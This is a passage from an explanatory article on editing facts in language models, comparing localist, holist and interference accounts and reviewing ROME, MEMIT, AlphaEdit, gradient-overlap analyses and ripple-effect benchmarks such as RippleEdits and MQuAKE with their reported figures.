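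An edit is most likely to disturb other facts about the same subject. The key identifies Messi but not the question, so a prompt that begins with his name and asks about his mother receives the full shift. To protect the answer about his mother, $v_*$ has to be chosen so that it changes what later layers compute about his team and nothing else. Good scores on CounterFact's neighbouring subjects don't test this, because those subjects are different people and places, with different keys.

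In *Understanding the Side Effects of Rank-One Knowledge Editing*, Takahashi, Kamoda and colleagues (2025) directly measured how strongly an edit pushes on other facts. They trained small models on artificial facts about 200 entities, so they knew everything the models had learned, and then edited them with ROME. In all six models, the push was larger for facts that shared the edited subject than for facts that shared the relation. The gap was widest in a 6-layer model (19.2 against 3.8) and narrowest in a 24-layer one (5.9 against 4.7). The edits also did far more damage to the same-subject facts.

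### From one fact to thousands

ROME edits one fact at a time, and repeating it eventually ruins the model. In *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) used ROME to make 10,000 edits to GPT-J. Only 21% of the edits worked, and accuracy on unrelated questions fell from 27% to 0.9%.

Their own method, MEMIT, writes all the facts together. If the columns of $K_1$ are the keys of the new facts and the columns of $R$ are the differences between their new and old values, the correction to one layer is

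$$\Delta = RK_1^\top (C_0 + K_1K_1^\top)^{-1}$$

Here $C_0$ serves the same purpose as $C$, but is multiplied by a constant that sets how much weight the old memories get. MEMIT no longer requires each new key to produce exactly its new value, and instead finds the best compromise between new facts and old ones. The shift for any other key is now a weighted sum of the differences in $R$, so an unedited fact stays completely unchanged only if the contributions of thousands of edits vanish or cancel.

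MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers (3 to 8 in GPT-J), because many small changes tend to do less harm than one large one. Layer 3 supplies a sixth of the change, layer 4 a fifth of what is left, and so on until layer 8 supplies the remainder. The developer has to collect the keys again before editing each layer because, as *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) explains, an edit to an earlier layer alters the activations that all later MLPs receive. The formula for ROME's side effect is likewise exact only at the edited layer, because the side effect changes the inputs to later layers, which are not linear.

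After 10,000 MEMIT edits, GPT-J gave the new answer 96.7% of the time, and its accuracy on unrelated questions was 26.6%, almost the same as before. The stable accuracy is limited evidence that the edits left other facts intact, because the questions cover a random sample of facts, most of which the model already got wrong before editing. Meng and colleagues had already warned in the ROME paper that this test detects damage poorly.

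AlphaEdit goes further and tries to rule out damage to chosen facts by construction. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, collect the keys of facts to protect in a matrix $K_0$, usually from 100,000 Wikipedia triples. They then compute a projection $P$ that removes from any key the part lying along the protected keys. If the correction is $\Delta P$ instead of $\Delta$, then

$$(W + \Delta P)K_0 = WK_0$$

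because $PK_0 = 0$. Whatever $\Delta$ is, the layer's output for the protected keys stays the same. An extra term in the calculation discourages changes to facts that earlier edits wrote.

In practice the protection is approximate. There are far more protected keys than dimensions, so there may be no direction that all of them avoid. Fang and colleagues therefore count a direction as free if the protected keys use it very little (technically, if its eigenvalue is at most 0.01). They compared the methods on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model after 2,000 CounterFact edits, applied in batches one after another:

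| | New answer ahead of the old | Same, when rephrased | Correct answer ahead for neighbouring subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 7.9% | 10.6% | 89.5% |
| ROME | 64.4% | 61.4% | 49.4% |
| MEMIT | 65.7% | 64.7% | 51.6% |
| AlphaEdit | 98.9% | 94.2% | 67.9% |

AlphaEdit is clearly the best of the three, but it still loses more than 20 points on neighbouring subjects. Its projection can separate Messi from other people, but it can't protect the answer about his mother while the developer changes his team if the layer looks up both facts with the same key. If that key is among the protected ones, the projection reduces it to zero and no edit is possible. Otherwise, the whole shift applies to both answers.

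Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, confirmed these scores and then kept editing. After 5,000 edits, the success rate fell to between 48% and 49% in all four models tested. GPT-J's success rate was back at 97.8% after 10,000 edits, which they could not explain. The projection comes from a fixed sample of facts, and they suggest that the free directions may run out.

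The method also failed on two newer architectures, with success rates of 45% on Gemma 2 and 49% on Phi-3. Gemma 2 rescales the output of each MLP before adding it to the running total, which may break the assumption that a change in $W$ carries through in proportion. The edited models also often produced incoherent text, although a fault in the published code may partly explain this.

### Whether locating a fact helps to edit it

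ROME's success seemed to confirm that middle MLP layers store facts. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether causal tracing identifies the best place to edit. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J and edited each one at several layers. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, an edit should work best at the layers where its trace is strongest.

Hase and colleagues found that a stronger trace at a layer did not predict a more successful edit there. At layer 6, ROME's usual choice for this model, edits worked slightly worse for facts with a stronger trace (a correlation of −0.13), and at most other layers there was almost no relationship. The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%. For many facts, the trace peaked outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT normally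 edit, but the edits still worked.

They then tried tasks that might suit tracing better. These were erasing facts, strengthening them, and forcing the model to give the right answer even with noise on the subject's name. The forcing task copies the set-up of tracing, and tracing helped most there. It explained about 3% more of the variation, far less than the choice of layer did.

Their explanation is that an edit at one layer can override what other layers contribute. They sum this up as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do."

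Meng and colleagues' conjecture that any middle layer could store any fact already allows for much of this. Tracing also remains useful for other purposes, since it drew attention to the last token of the subject's name, where edits work better than at other tokens. The results come from tests of GPT-J and GPT-2 XL on short English prompts about simple facts, so they might not hold for other models or kinds of knowledge.

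Localists cannot infer from a successful edit that the network stored the fact in the edited place. If the edit overrides the old fact instead of replacing it, the old information may still be elsewhere in the network, and the network could use it to answer a differently worded question.

Part of this dispute is about the word "localized", which people use for at least three claims:

- A small part of the network contains enough information for someone to read the fact off it.
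- Changing the activity of a small part of the network changes whether the model states the fact.
- Changing the weights in a small part of the network can replace the fact with a new one.

Geva and colleagues' patterns support the claim about reading, causal tracing supports the claim about activity, and ROME supports the claim about weights. None of these claims implies the others. Information readable from a vector may play no part in the model's answer, and Hase and colleagues found that tests of the activity and weight claims can identify different layers. An edit to a small region does not necessarily have a small effect, since ROME's edit also changes what the model computes for other inputs.

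### Features as the separate units

Localists can also argue that these experiments examined the wrong units. If single neurons respond to mixtures of unrelated things because the network superposes its features, representing them with overlapping sets of neurons, then the separate units may be the features rather than the neurons. Templeton and colleagues trained auxiliary networks called sparse autoencoders on Claude to find these features.

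Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *The Knowledge Microscope*, compared features with neurons in two Gemma 2 models. Removing the most active feature for a fact cut the probability of the correct answer by about 60%, roughly three times the effect of removing one neuron. These features came from the running total after each MLP, which also includes the output of earlier layers, so the comparison with neurons is not quite even. But features taken from the MLP activations alone also had a larger effect than neurons. Removing all strongly active units from the smaller model cut the probability by 73% with MLP features and 45% with neurons.

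A feature that has a larger effect on the target may also be active for other facts. To test for this, Chen and colleagues picked five relations, including employer and official language, and identified the features and neurons active for those facts. They then gave the models sets of 2,591 facts in which the share from the five relations rose in steps from 0% to 100%. The features were strongly active only for facts from the chosen relations, while the neurons also responded to other facts.

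This is good evidence that features separate groups of relations better than neurons do. Chen and colleagues did not test single facts, because each fact activates so few features that two facts could look separate by chance. A feature for "employer" would pass their test but still be useless for changing one person's employer without changing everyone else's. Their feature-based editing method, FeatureErase, removed private information from models more reliably than neuron-based methods and did less harm to general abilities.

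The advantage over neurons may also be smaller than these figures suggest. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) examines the MLP's own keys and values, as Geva and colleagues did, and finds them nearly as interpretable as the features sparse autoencoders learn.

In 2024, Lewis Smith, a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, questioned the assumption behind much of this work. He thinks there is good evidence that networks represent some properties as directions, but he thinks a stronger claim, which he calls the strong feature hypothesis, is probably false. Under this hypothesis, everything a network computes consists of operations on such directions, each with one meaning that people can understand, so a long enough list of features would describe the model completely.

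One of his objections concerns what a list of features would contain. A network might represent coloured shapes by adding a direction for one of three colours to a direction for one of three shapes. Six features describe this network, but a sparse autoencoder with room for more can learn nine, one for each combination. "Red circle" then looks like a separate item, but it isn't, because if the six directions are at right angles, removing the "red circle" direction from every activation also removes half of the "circle" component of a blue circle.

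Smith also doubts that each feature has a meaning of its own. A program may use a counter to track how often it has repeated a step, and nobody could work out what the counter is for from the program's inputs and outputs alone. Similarly, a feature's meaning may depend on how the rest of the network uses it. This is close to the holist idea that a word's meaning is its inferential role.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett raised the objection that matters most for editing, which is that a system can know something without representing it anywhere. A chess program may always move its knights correctly because of many small habits that together amount to the rule, even though no part of the program represents the rule. If all knowledge had to be explicitly represented, interpreting each representation would take further knowledge, which would also have to be represented, and so on without end.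 This kind of tacit knowledge has no feature that a developer could change.

A localist can reply that editing doesn't need the strong hypothesis. To change one concept, a developer only needs that concept to have its own direction, and can test this by changing the direction and checking the results. This reply is more convincing for changing knowledge than for showing that it is gone, since some of the knowledge may never have had a feature.

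## The interference view that edits spread through shared parameters

On the interference view, an edit spreads because the network uses the same weights for many facts. Training often gives related facts overlapping weights, so an edit's effects will partly follow how facts are related in meaning, but only to the extent that related facts share weights.

### How a training step on one fact affects another

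Let $\theta$ be the list of all the model's weights. The loss $L_i(\theta)$ on fact $i$ is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the desired answer, so a lower loss is better. The gradient $g_i = \nabla L_i(\theta)$ records how fast that loss rises as each weight increases. A training step of size $h$ moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction:

$$\theta' = \theta - h g_i$$

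Any small change $\Delta\theta$ in the weights changes the loss on another fact $j$ by about $g_j \cdot \Delta\theta$. Here $\Delta\theta = -hg_i$, so

$$L_j(\theta') - L_j(\theta) \approx -h\, g_i \cdot g_j$$

The error in this approximation shrinks with $h^2$, so it is negligible for small enough steps. As an example, take a model with only two weights, a step size of 0.01, and an edited fact whose gradient is $(2, 1)$:

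| Fact | Gradient | Dot product with $(2, 1)$ | Change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited fact | $(2, 1)$ | 5 | −0.05 |
| Fact A | $(1, 1)$ | 3 | −0.03 |
| Fact B | $(1, -2)$ | 0 | 0 |
| Fact C | $(-1, 1)$ | −1 | +0.01 |

The step helps fact A, does not change B, and harms C. After Messi's transfer, the answer to the league question should become "Major League Soccer", so the developer wants a positive dot product for that question. The answer to the question about his mother should stay the same, so a dot product of zero is enough.

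For a single weight matrix, the dot product splits into two factors. Suppose the matrix turns a key $k$ into an output $Wk$, and let $\delta$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to that output. The gradient for the matrix is then $\delta k^\top$, and

$$g_i \cdot g_j = (k_i \cdot k_j)(\delta_i \cdot \delta_j)$$

The first factor is the overlap between keys, which also determines how far a ROME edit reaches. The second is positive if both desired answers require the output to move in similar directions. Two questions about Messi can therefore share a key without interfering with each other if their $\delta$ vectors are at right angles. For a whole network, the dot product is a sum of such terms over matrices and tokens.

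In 2024, Ren and Sutherland derived a closely related formula for the model's predicted probabilities. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) applies this formula to models that refuse harmless requests. The part of the formula that links the two inputs again consists of dot products of gradients.

These gradient dot products are the same in either order, so training on fact A affects fact B as much as training on B affects A, to a first approximation, as *Empirical influence functions to understand the logic of fine-tuning* (2024) notes. Implication often holds in only one direction. Messi's club implies which league he plays in, but the league doesn't imply his club because it has many clubs. Yet if a training step towards "Inter Miami" lowers the loss on "Major League Soccer", an equal step towards "Major League Soccer" lowers the loss on "Inter Miami" by about the same amount. Gradient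 overlap therefore can't match implication in general, however well a model has learned its facts.

Real edits usually take many steps, and the gradients change along the way. According to *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025), Ren and Sutherland found that the relative influence of one example on others stays roughly stable while a language model is fine-tuned. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) found that the overlaps change in size but mostly keep their pattern. The approximation is most reliable when the weights stay near their starting values. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) proves a limit on how far a fine-tuned model can deviate from the approximation, and shows that penalizing movement away from the original weights keeps the model close to it.

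### Superposition and interference weights

Features stored in superposition also overlap, but in a space with many dimensions the overlaps can be very small. Take two vectors of length 1 in $d$ dimensions, one fixed and one random, and turn the axes so that the fixed vector lies along the first axis. Their dot product is now the first coordinate of the random vector. The squares of its $d$ coordinates add up to 1, and no coordinate is special, so each square averages $1/d$. The typical size of the dot product is therefore

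$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}$$

The vectors in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 have 4,096 dimensions, so the typical overlap between two random directions is $1/\sqrt{4096} = 1/64$, or about 0.016. Adding one unit of a feature would typically shift the model's reading of a random other feature by about 1.6% of a unit. An overlap of 0.1, more than six times the typical size, would almost never arise by chance.

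Small overlaps add up, though. If 100 random features are active at equal strength, their combined effect on the reading of another feature is typically $\sqrt{100}/64$, or about 0.16. With 4,096 active features, it reaches 1, which is as large as the signal. Superposition therefore works only if few features are active at once.

Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, studied what superposition does to the connections between features. Their simplest model squeezes a list of features $x$ into fewer dimensions and then tries to recover it:

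$$x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b)$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of $W$ is one feature's direction, so each entry of $W^\top W$ is the dot product of two directions and acts as a weight connecting those features. Suppose three features lie in a plane at 120 degrees to one another, with dot products of −0.5, and $b = 0$. If only the first is active, the output before ReLU is $(1, -0.5, -0.5)$, and ReLU turns this into $(1, 0, 0)$, which matches the input exactly. If the first two are active, the output after ReLU is $(0.5, 0.5, 0)$. Adding the first feature to an input that already contains the second therefore halves the second feature's output, whatever the two features represent.

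Olah and colleagues call such connections interference weights, as opposed to the real weights that help the model do its task. They trained two toy models with 100 features in 20 dimensions from different random starting points. The real weights were positive in both models, while the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. Researchers at Anthropic had seen a similar pattern in a real one-layer language model. In a more complicated toy model, real and interference weights overlapped in size, so ignoring small weights couldn't remove the interference.

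Olah and colleagues describe these results as preliminary and ask readers to treat them with low confidence. They suspect that alignment researchers can mostly ignore interference weights, but they aren't fully convinced. Someone editing a model has less reason to ignore these weights, because they are real connections in the network and an edit can act through them.

In real models, the activations for different facts overlap much more than random directions do. Baser and colleagues compared activations for 11,427 facts, taken at the last token of the subject's name in a layer about a third of the way through the network. Most pairs had a cosine between 0.2 and 0.6 in all three models tested, two of which have 4,096-dimensional activations. These raw activations include any component that all such vectors share, so the overlap doesn't show that the model has mixed up the facts' individual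 features.

Overlap between directions also does not fully predict the effect of a large change. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained two vectors that each steered a model towards a different task when added to its activations. Adding both vectors together steered the model towards an unrelated third task. Hewitt also found a single vector that steered a model towards four different tasks at four different strengths. Neither result would be possible if effects scaled and added up, as they do for very small changes.

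### Gradient similarity and its three failure cases

Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, tested whether edits spread further to facts with similar gradients. Their measure, GradSim, is the cosine

$$\mathrm{GradSim}(x, y) = \cos\big(\nabla_\theta P(a_x \mid q_x),\ \nabla_\theta P(a_y \mid q_y)\big)$$

where $x$ is the fact to be edited, $y$ is a related fact, and $P(a \mid q)$ is the probability of answer $a$ to question $q$. The gradient of a probability lies along the same line as the gradient of the corresponding loss, so this is also the cosine between the two loss gradients. It ignores their lengths and uses the answers from before the edit, which makes it an indirect measure of what the edit will do.

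Qin and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL and the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA 2 with ROME and MEMIT. The edits came from RippleEdits, mostly from its section on popular entities, which the models were likely to know. For each related question, they sampled 50 answers and counted how many contained the correct one. They also measured how much the edit raised the log-probability of the correct answer, and what fraction this was of the gain on the edited fact.

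Among facts that should change, GradSim's correlation with these scores was as high as 0.85. The points fell into two clusters, probably because some edits worked and others failed. Two well-separated clusters can produce a high correlation even if GradSim predicts little within either one.

GradSim did not correlate significantly with changes in facts that should stay the same. Qin and colleagues conclude that GradSim is specific to wanted changes, but the interference view predicts that overlap should matter for both kinds of fact. Their way of measuring change may explain the discrepancy. They recorded whether the probability of the correct answer rose or fell, so if GradSim tracks only the size of a change, it could show no correlation with their scores. Baser and colleagues measured only the size of each change across 1,000 pairs of edited and unedited facts, and found rank correlations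 with GradSim from 0.31 to 0.69.

Qin and colleagues also examined three kinds of failure, using edits such as changing Leonardo DiCaprio's citizenship from the United States to Syria:

- **Negation.** The edited models complete "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". The edit raises the probability of "Syria" in the negated sentence almost in proportion to its rise in the original one, and GradSim between the two sentences is very high.
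- **Over-ripple errors.** Asked what language DiCaprio speaks, the edited model may answer "Syria" instead of "Arabic". For the language question, GradSim with the edited fact is much higher for the wrong answer, "Syria", than for the right one.
- **Transfer across languages.** In Baichuan, a model for Chinese and English, edits made in one language mostly fail to change answers in the other. GradSim between the two versions of a fact is close to zero.

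The paper's abstract attributes these failures to very low GradSim, but this is clearly wrong for negation, where the overlap is too high. The two factors in the formula for a weight matrix may explain the failures. The original and negated sentences share most of their words and have the same answer, so both factors are probably large. The language question shares DiCaprio's name, so its key may be close to the edited one, but only the answer "Syria" requires the same change in output. A translated question has different words and apparently uses different enough weights that the edit doesn't affect it.

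In all three cases, the edit spreads most to the facts that overlap most with the edited fact, rather than to those that follow from it. This is good evidence for the interference view, though Qin and colleagues found only correlations. An experiment that changed only the overlap between two facts would be more convincing.

### Damage to facts nearby in hidden space

Editing a model's fact about Messi's team can damage other facts about Messi, or facts about other people whose representations resemble his. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing*, call the first damage in the same entity and the second damage in hidden space. They argue that the first is a case of the second, because facts about one entity tend to have similar representations.

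They tested this on GPT-2 XL with 30,319 triples from a knowledge graph based on Wikipedia. For each edit, they measured distance to other facts in two ways. One was the number of links in the knowledge graph, and the other was the number of links in a similarity graph, which connects triples with similar representations in the model. They measured damage by the rise in perplexity, which is higher when the model finds a true statement less likely. After 200 MEMIT edits to closely connected facts, the average changes were:

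| | One link away | Two links away | Not connected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge graph | −0.66 | +0.34 | +2.61 |
| Similarity graph | +1.18 | +0.31 | −0.80 |

Facts with no connection to the edits in the knowledge graph suffered most, the opposite of what distance in that graph would suggest. In the similarity graph, the nearest facts suffered most, as the interference view predicts, but this pattern did not hold for every method. After 50 scattered ROME edits, perplexity rose by 981 to 1,002 at all three distances in the similarity graph. The model had largely broken down by then, so these results are weak evidence about where a milder edit would do damage.

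Wang and colleagues also made 100 MEMIT edits in sequence and mapped the damage as a network, linking each edited entity to the entities its edit affected most. As they added edits, the network became more like the similarity graph and less like the knowledge graph. They report that even the best editing method severely damaged 16.51% of unrelated facts. That figure is hard to reconcile with their finding that a single edit significantly changed only a few triples.

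Baser and colleagues found that similarity between activations predicts damage better than GradSim does, with rank correlations from 0.70 to 0.92. These correlations are probably somewhat high, because they chose the 1,000 pairs to cover a wide range of effect sizes, which tends to strengthen a correlation. Their layer-by-layer analysis gives only 0.62 to 0.71 for Llama 3. Damage was slight below a cosine similarity of about 0.7 and rose sharply above it.

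Linking every pair of facts in GPT-J with a cosine above 0.7 produced a cluster of 1,149 facts about 397 subjects. Nearly 88% of its links joined facts about different subjects, although many of these links may involve the same relation, such as citizenship. High overlap did not guarantee damage. In GPT-2 XL, the facts about the capitals of Denmark and Sweden had a cosine of 0.88, but editing Denmark's capital to London changed the log-probability of "Stockholm" by only 0.07.

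Some of the overlap between facts, however, seems to help an edit reach the right ones. In Huang and colleagues' tests on GPT-J, editing one fact more often produced the implied changes in related facts when the facts had tended to move together in the model's parameters since pre-training. This tendency was less strongly linked to unwanted damage.

### How far real neurons mix unrelated concepts

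The interference view would look strongest if networks represented unrelated concepts with the same neurons. For years, researchers thought they did. Anthropic (2023) cited a neuron in an image model that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and described many neurons as responding to similar mixtures.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata (2026) argues that this evidence was misread. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. A neuron may seem to mix unrelated things because it developed from detecting one into detecting the next. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself". The percentages depend on how much weight one gives to weak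 activations and on what counts as one job.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Anthropic researchers Shone and Dunlap (2026) reached a similar conclusion by looking at both what activates neurons and what neurons add to a model's output. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

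A neuron with one clear meaning can connect unrelated facts. In Llama 3.1, Shone and Dunlap found a neuron that adds "John" when the prompt concerns either John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, or the author of the fourth Gospel. Changing that neuron's output would affect what the model computes for both, though the effect on either answer might be small because many other neurons contribute. Fine-tuning also seems to work through existing neurons. Their companion study of safety applications, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), found that fine-tuning reuses functions the neurons acquired in pre-training.

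Networks also use many neurons at a time. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the specialized parts of a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the loss rose by only 2.9%. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same limit on the rise in loss to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. Two tokens that each used a random 21.5% of the neurons would still have about a fifth of their neurons in common.

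Interference could also arise outside the neurons. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects features to share directions in the running total passed between layers, where the need for compression is greater, but not in the neurons. An edit's keys depend on that running total, so two facts could have overlapping keys even if every neuron had a single meaning.

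The 2026 findings therefore weaken one version of the interference view, in which edits affect arbitrary facts because neurons hold arbitrary mixtures. They leave the more general claim, that edits spread through shared parameters, largely intact. If neurons group related things, an edit should mostly reach facts that share a concept with its target, which is closer to what a holist would predict. But it will also reach facts that ought to stay the same, because they can use the same concept as facts that ought to change.

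### Where the three views disagree

For the holist view, the table assumes that the network keeps its answers consistent with one another, since holism alone does not predict them.

| Question | Holist view | Localist view | Interference view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do implied changes follow an edit? | Yes, whatever the wording or language | Only if the model works out the other answer from the edited fact | Only where the edit happens to push towards the right new answer |
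| Where do collateral changes fall? | Almost nowhere, since a consistent network leaves independent facts alone | On a few facts that the edit failed to separate from its target | On facts with overlapping keys, gradients or directions, related or not |
| Do concepts behave like facts? | No, more depends on a concept, so changing it should change more | Yes, if the concept has a direction of its own | Partly, but a widely used concept shares weights with more of the network |
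| If a representation moves, has its meaning changed? | Yes, if its relations to other concepts have changed | No, if the model still uses it for the same thing | Not necessarily, because shared weights can move it as a side effect |

The most useful tests of the first two questions compare statements that are close in meaning but share few weights, or the reverse. A fact and its translation have the same meaning, so a consistent network should change both answers after an edit. Under the interference view, the edit will miss the translation if the translation uses different weights. Qin and colleagues' results for Chinese and English favour the interference view here. Measuring how far a representation moves will not settle the last question, because all three views allow it to move.

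## Do the facts that should change with an edit change?

Suppose a developer edits a language model to change which basketball player won last season's most valuable player award. The old winner should lose the title, but it is less clear whether his team's record should change too. Voters tend to favour players on winning teams, so his team may have won fewer games than the model had learned, or the voters may have preferred someone else. Researchers have to decide which facts should change before they can test whether an edit changed the right ones.

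### What ought to follow from an edit

Hase, Hofweber and colleagues argue in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* that this decision often has no clear answer. They see editing as a form of belief revision, an old philosophical problem about how a rational person should change their beliefs after learning something new. Under the classical theory, people should keep their beliefs consistent and give up the ones that explain least. Philosophers have proposed many standards for picking those beliefs but have not settled on one. Quine also thought people had wide latitude in what to revise.

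The paper lists twelve open problems, and its published version thirteen. Several concern what should follow from an edit:

- An edit can fit several possible worlds. If Obama and Trudeau are compatriots, they could both be American, both Canadian, or both from somewhere else. Even an edit saying that the British prime minister no longer lives at 10 Downing Street leaves open where he lives instead.
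- Some edits have consequences that nobody can list. If the moon is made of cheese, either the Apollo astronauts brought back cheese and reported it as rock, or something stranger happened.
- Many consequences are only probable. If a newly discovered species turns out to be a vertebrate, the chance that it is venomous should change, but experts may disagree about how much. Averaging the answers of two opposed camps can give a figure that neither accepts.
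- What follows depends on what the model already treats as true. Seeing a green apple is very weak evidence that all ravens are black, because the apple is a non-black thing that turned out not to be a raven. But if it was the last unseen object in the world, and every raven so far was black, it settles the matter. Two rational people can therefore draw different conclusions from the same fact.

Other problems on the list give reasons why a model might not update related facts at all. A model trained on text by millions of people may imitate many people with different beliefs instead of having one set of its own. If so, it is unclear whose beliefs an edit changes. The model may also be more like a database, which stores whatever people put in it, consistent or not. And training on a fixed body of text never required the model to revise anything. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues see little reason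 to expect that a few training steps on the title of Beyoncé's latest album would make a model update related facts the way a rational person would.

### Comparison with an ideal reasoner

To get a standard that doesn't require human judgment, they built an artificial world. Its 100,000 facts use names and relations from Wikidata, a large public knowledge graph, and some relations depend on others. For example, where a person studied affects their likely occupation. They generated 204 million tokens of simple, slightly noisy sentences about this world and trained an 83-million-parameter language model on them until it had memorized over 90% of the facts.

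They fitted a statistical model to the same sentences to serve as the ideal reasoner, which updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule. It estimates where a person studied by counting sentences, starting from one imaginary sentence for each possible school. It then estimates the person's occupation by averaging over the schools:

$$P(\text{occupation}) = \sum_{\text{school}} P(\text{occupation} \mid \text{school})\, P(\text{school})$$

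Suppose there are only two schools, and seven sentences place Arthur Green at the architecture school and one at the law school. With one imaginary sentence added for each school, the probabilities are 8/10 and 2/10. If 70% of the architecture school's graduates and 5% of the law school's are architects, the probability that Green is an architect is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.57. An edit then places him at the law school, and the reasoner counts it as 1,000 new sentences. The probability that he went to the law school rises to 1,002/1,010, and the probability that he is an architect falls to about 0.06.

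Hase, Hofweber and colleagues edited the language model by fine-tuning a rank-one change to its MLP matrices, then compared its answers with the reasoner's on 5,000 test cases. Some edits should also have changed the answer to a dependent question, such as the person's occupation. After these edits, the model gave the new answer to the edited question practically every time, but the right answer to the dependent question only 1% of the time. Its answers about other people hardly changed. Even after an edit saying that Grace Stone Coates studied at San Salvador University, the model still gave a low probability to the claim that the edited sentence is true.

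The 1% figure comes from only one editing method and a very small model. The model had memorized sentences containing "not", "and" and "or" without learning what these words mean, and its probabilities for logically related sentences were inconsistent even before the edit. The artificial world is also unusual, because each sentence about a person's occupation names one drawn at random from those typical of their school. The reasoner is therefore right to ignore these sentences once it has been given the person's school. In the real world, finding out that a film producer studied elsewhere doesn't change her occupation.

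### RippleEdits

Cohen and colleagues took the opposite approach with RippleEdits and used real facts whose consequences follow by rule. One of their edits gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. The benchmark has six kinds of test:

| Test | Question | Correct result after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Who is Nicholas Carminowe's sibling? | Prince |
| Compositionality I | What is the profession of Prince's sibling? | Carminowe's profession |
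| Compositionality II | Who is a sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | Carminowe, since Prince founded it |
| Subject aliasing | Who is a sibling of Prince Roger Nelson? | Carminowe, since this is Prince's full name |
| Preservation | Who is Prince's sibling, other than Carminowe? | Tyka Nelson, as before |
| Relation specificity | Who is Prince's mother? | The same person as before |

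The edits cover 2,000 facts recently added to Wikidata, 1,000 random facts and 1,000 facts about popular subjects, with about 19 to 27 test questions per edit. Cohen and colleagues counted only edits that had worked on the target question. They also dropped test questions if the model lacked the knowledge needed to answer them. For example, they asked about Prince's new siblings only if the model could already name the children of his new mother. This left between 29% of the questions (GPT-2 on recent facts) and 94% (GPT-3 on popular ones). Because of this filter, a failure means that the model had the other facts it needed but did not combine them with the new one. But the models answered different sets of questions, so comparisons between them are rough.

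Average accuracy for the editing methods ranged from 38% to 66%. Even these averages overstate how well edits spread, because they include subject aliasing, where accuracy was at least 86.8%. When Cohen and colleagues edited GPT-2 with ROME, the model passed 26.5% of the logical generalization tests and about 38% of each kind of compositionality test. MEND, which trains a second network to turn gradients into local edits, did better on logical generalization (39.1%) but much worse on compositionality (17.0% and 13.6%).

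Edits to popular subjects spread less well. With ROME on GPT-J, accuracy on logical generalization was 53.8% for random facts and 5.5% for popular ones. Cohen and colleagues suggest that popular subjects are harder because so many other facts depend on them. Larger models did better with ROME, in tests of models from 345 million to 20 billion parameters.

Stating the new fact in the prompt after the words "Imagine that" worked better than changing the weights. It beat ROME by more than 10 points on GPT-NeoX, a 20-billion-parameter model, and by 29 on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. With GPT-3, its averages ranged from 78% to 90%. But GPT-3 passed only 31% of the logical generalization tests for popular facts, partly because it often declined to answer. In a sample of 100 such questions, it gave answers like "unknown" 49% of the time, compared with 28% for LLaMA.

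Cohen and colleagues also examined 200 failures for each of three models, with ROME and with prompting. In at least 68% of them, the model no longer gave its old answer, so the edit had an effect, but the wrong one. These cases include both answers like "unknown" (27% to 71% of all failures) and wrong or irrelevant answers (18% to 42%). The sample also seems to include tests of facts that should have stayed the same, and those tests can fail only if the answer changes.

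### Questions that take several steps

RippleEdits goes no further than two hops from the edit. MQuAKE, a benchmark that Zhong and colleagues published in 2023, asks questions that take up to four. One can write such a question as a chain of triples, as *Reason-KE++* (2025) does:

$$(s_1, r_1, o_1),\ (s_2, r_2, o_2),\ \ldots,\ (s_n, r_n, o_n), \qquad s_{i+1} = o_i$$

The last object, $o_n$, is the answer. Changing one object also changes the subject of the next triple, which can alter everything after it. For example, the chain for "What is the citizenship of the author of *Misery*?" links the novel to Stephen King, and King to the United States. If an edit makes Richard Dawkins the author, the answer should become the United Kingdom.

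In *RippleCOT*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2024) compared several kinds of editing on MQuAKE's counterfactual questions. Their own method puts five worked examples in the prompt, each with a new fact, a question, the reasoning and the answer.

| Method | GPT-J | Vicuna-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 1.9% | 0.2% |
| MEMIT | 12.3% | 9.0% |
| ROME | 18.1% | 12.2% |
| New fact after "Imagine that" | 67.2% | 20.6% |
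| Prompt with "Think step by step" | 59.3% | 20.0% |
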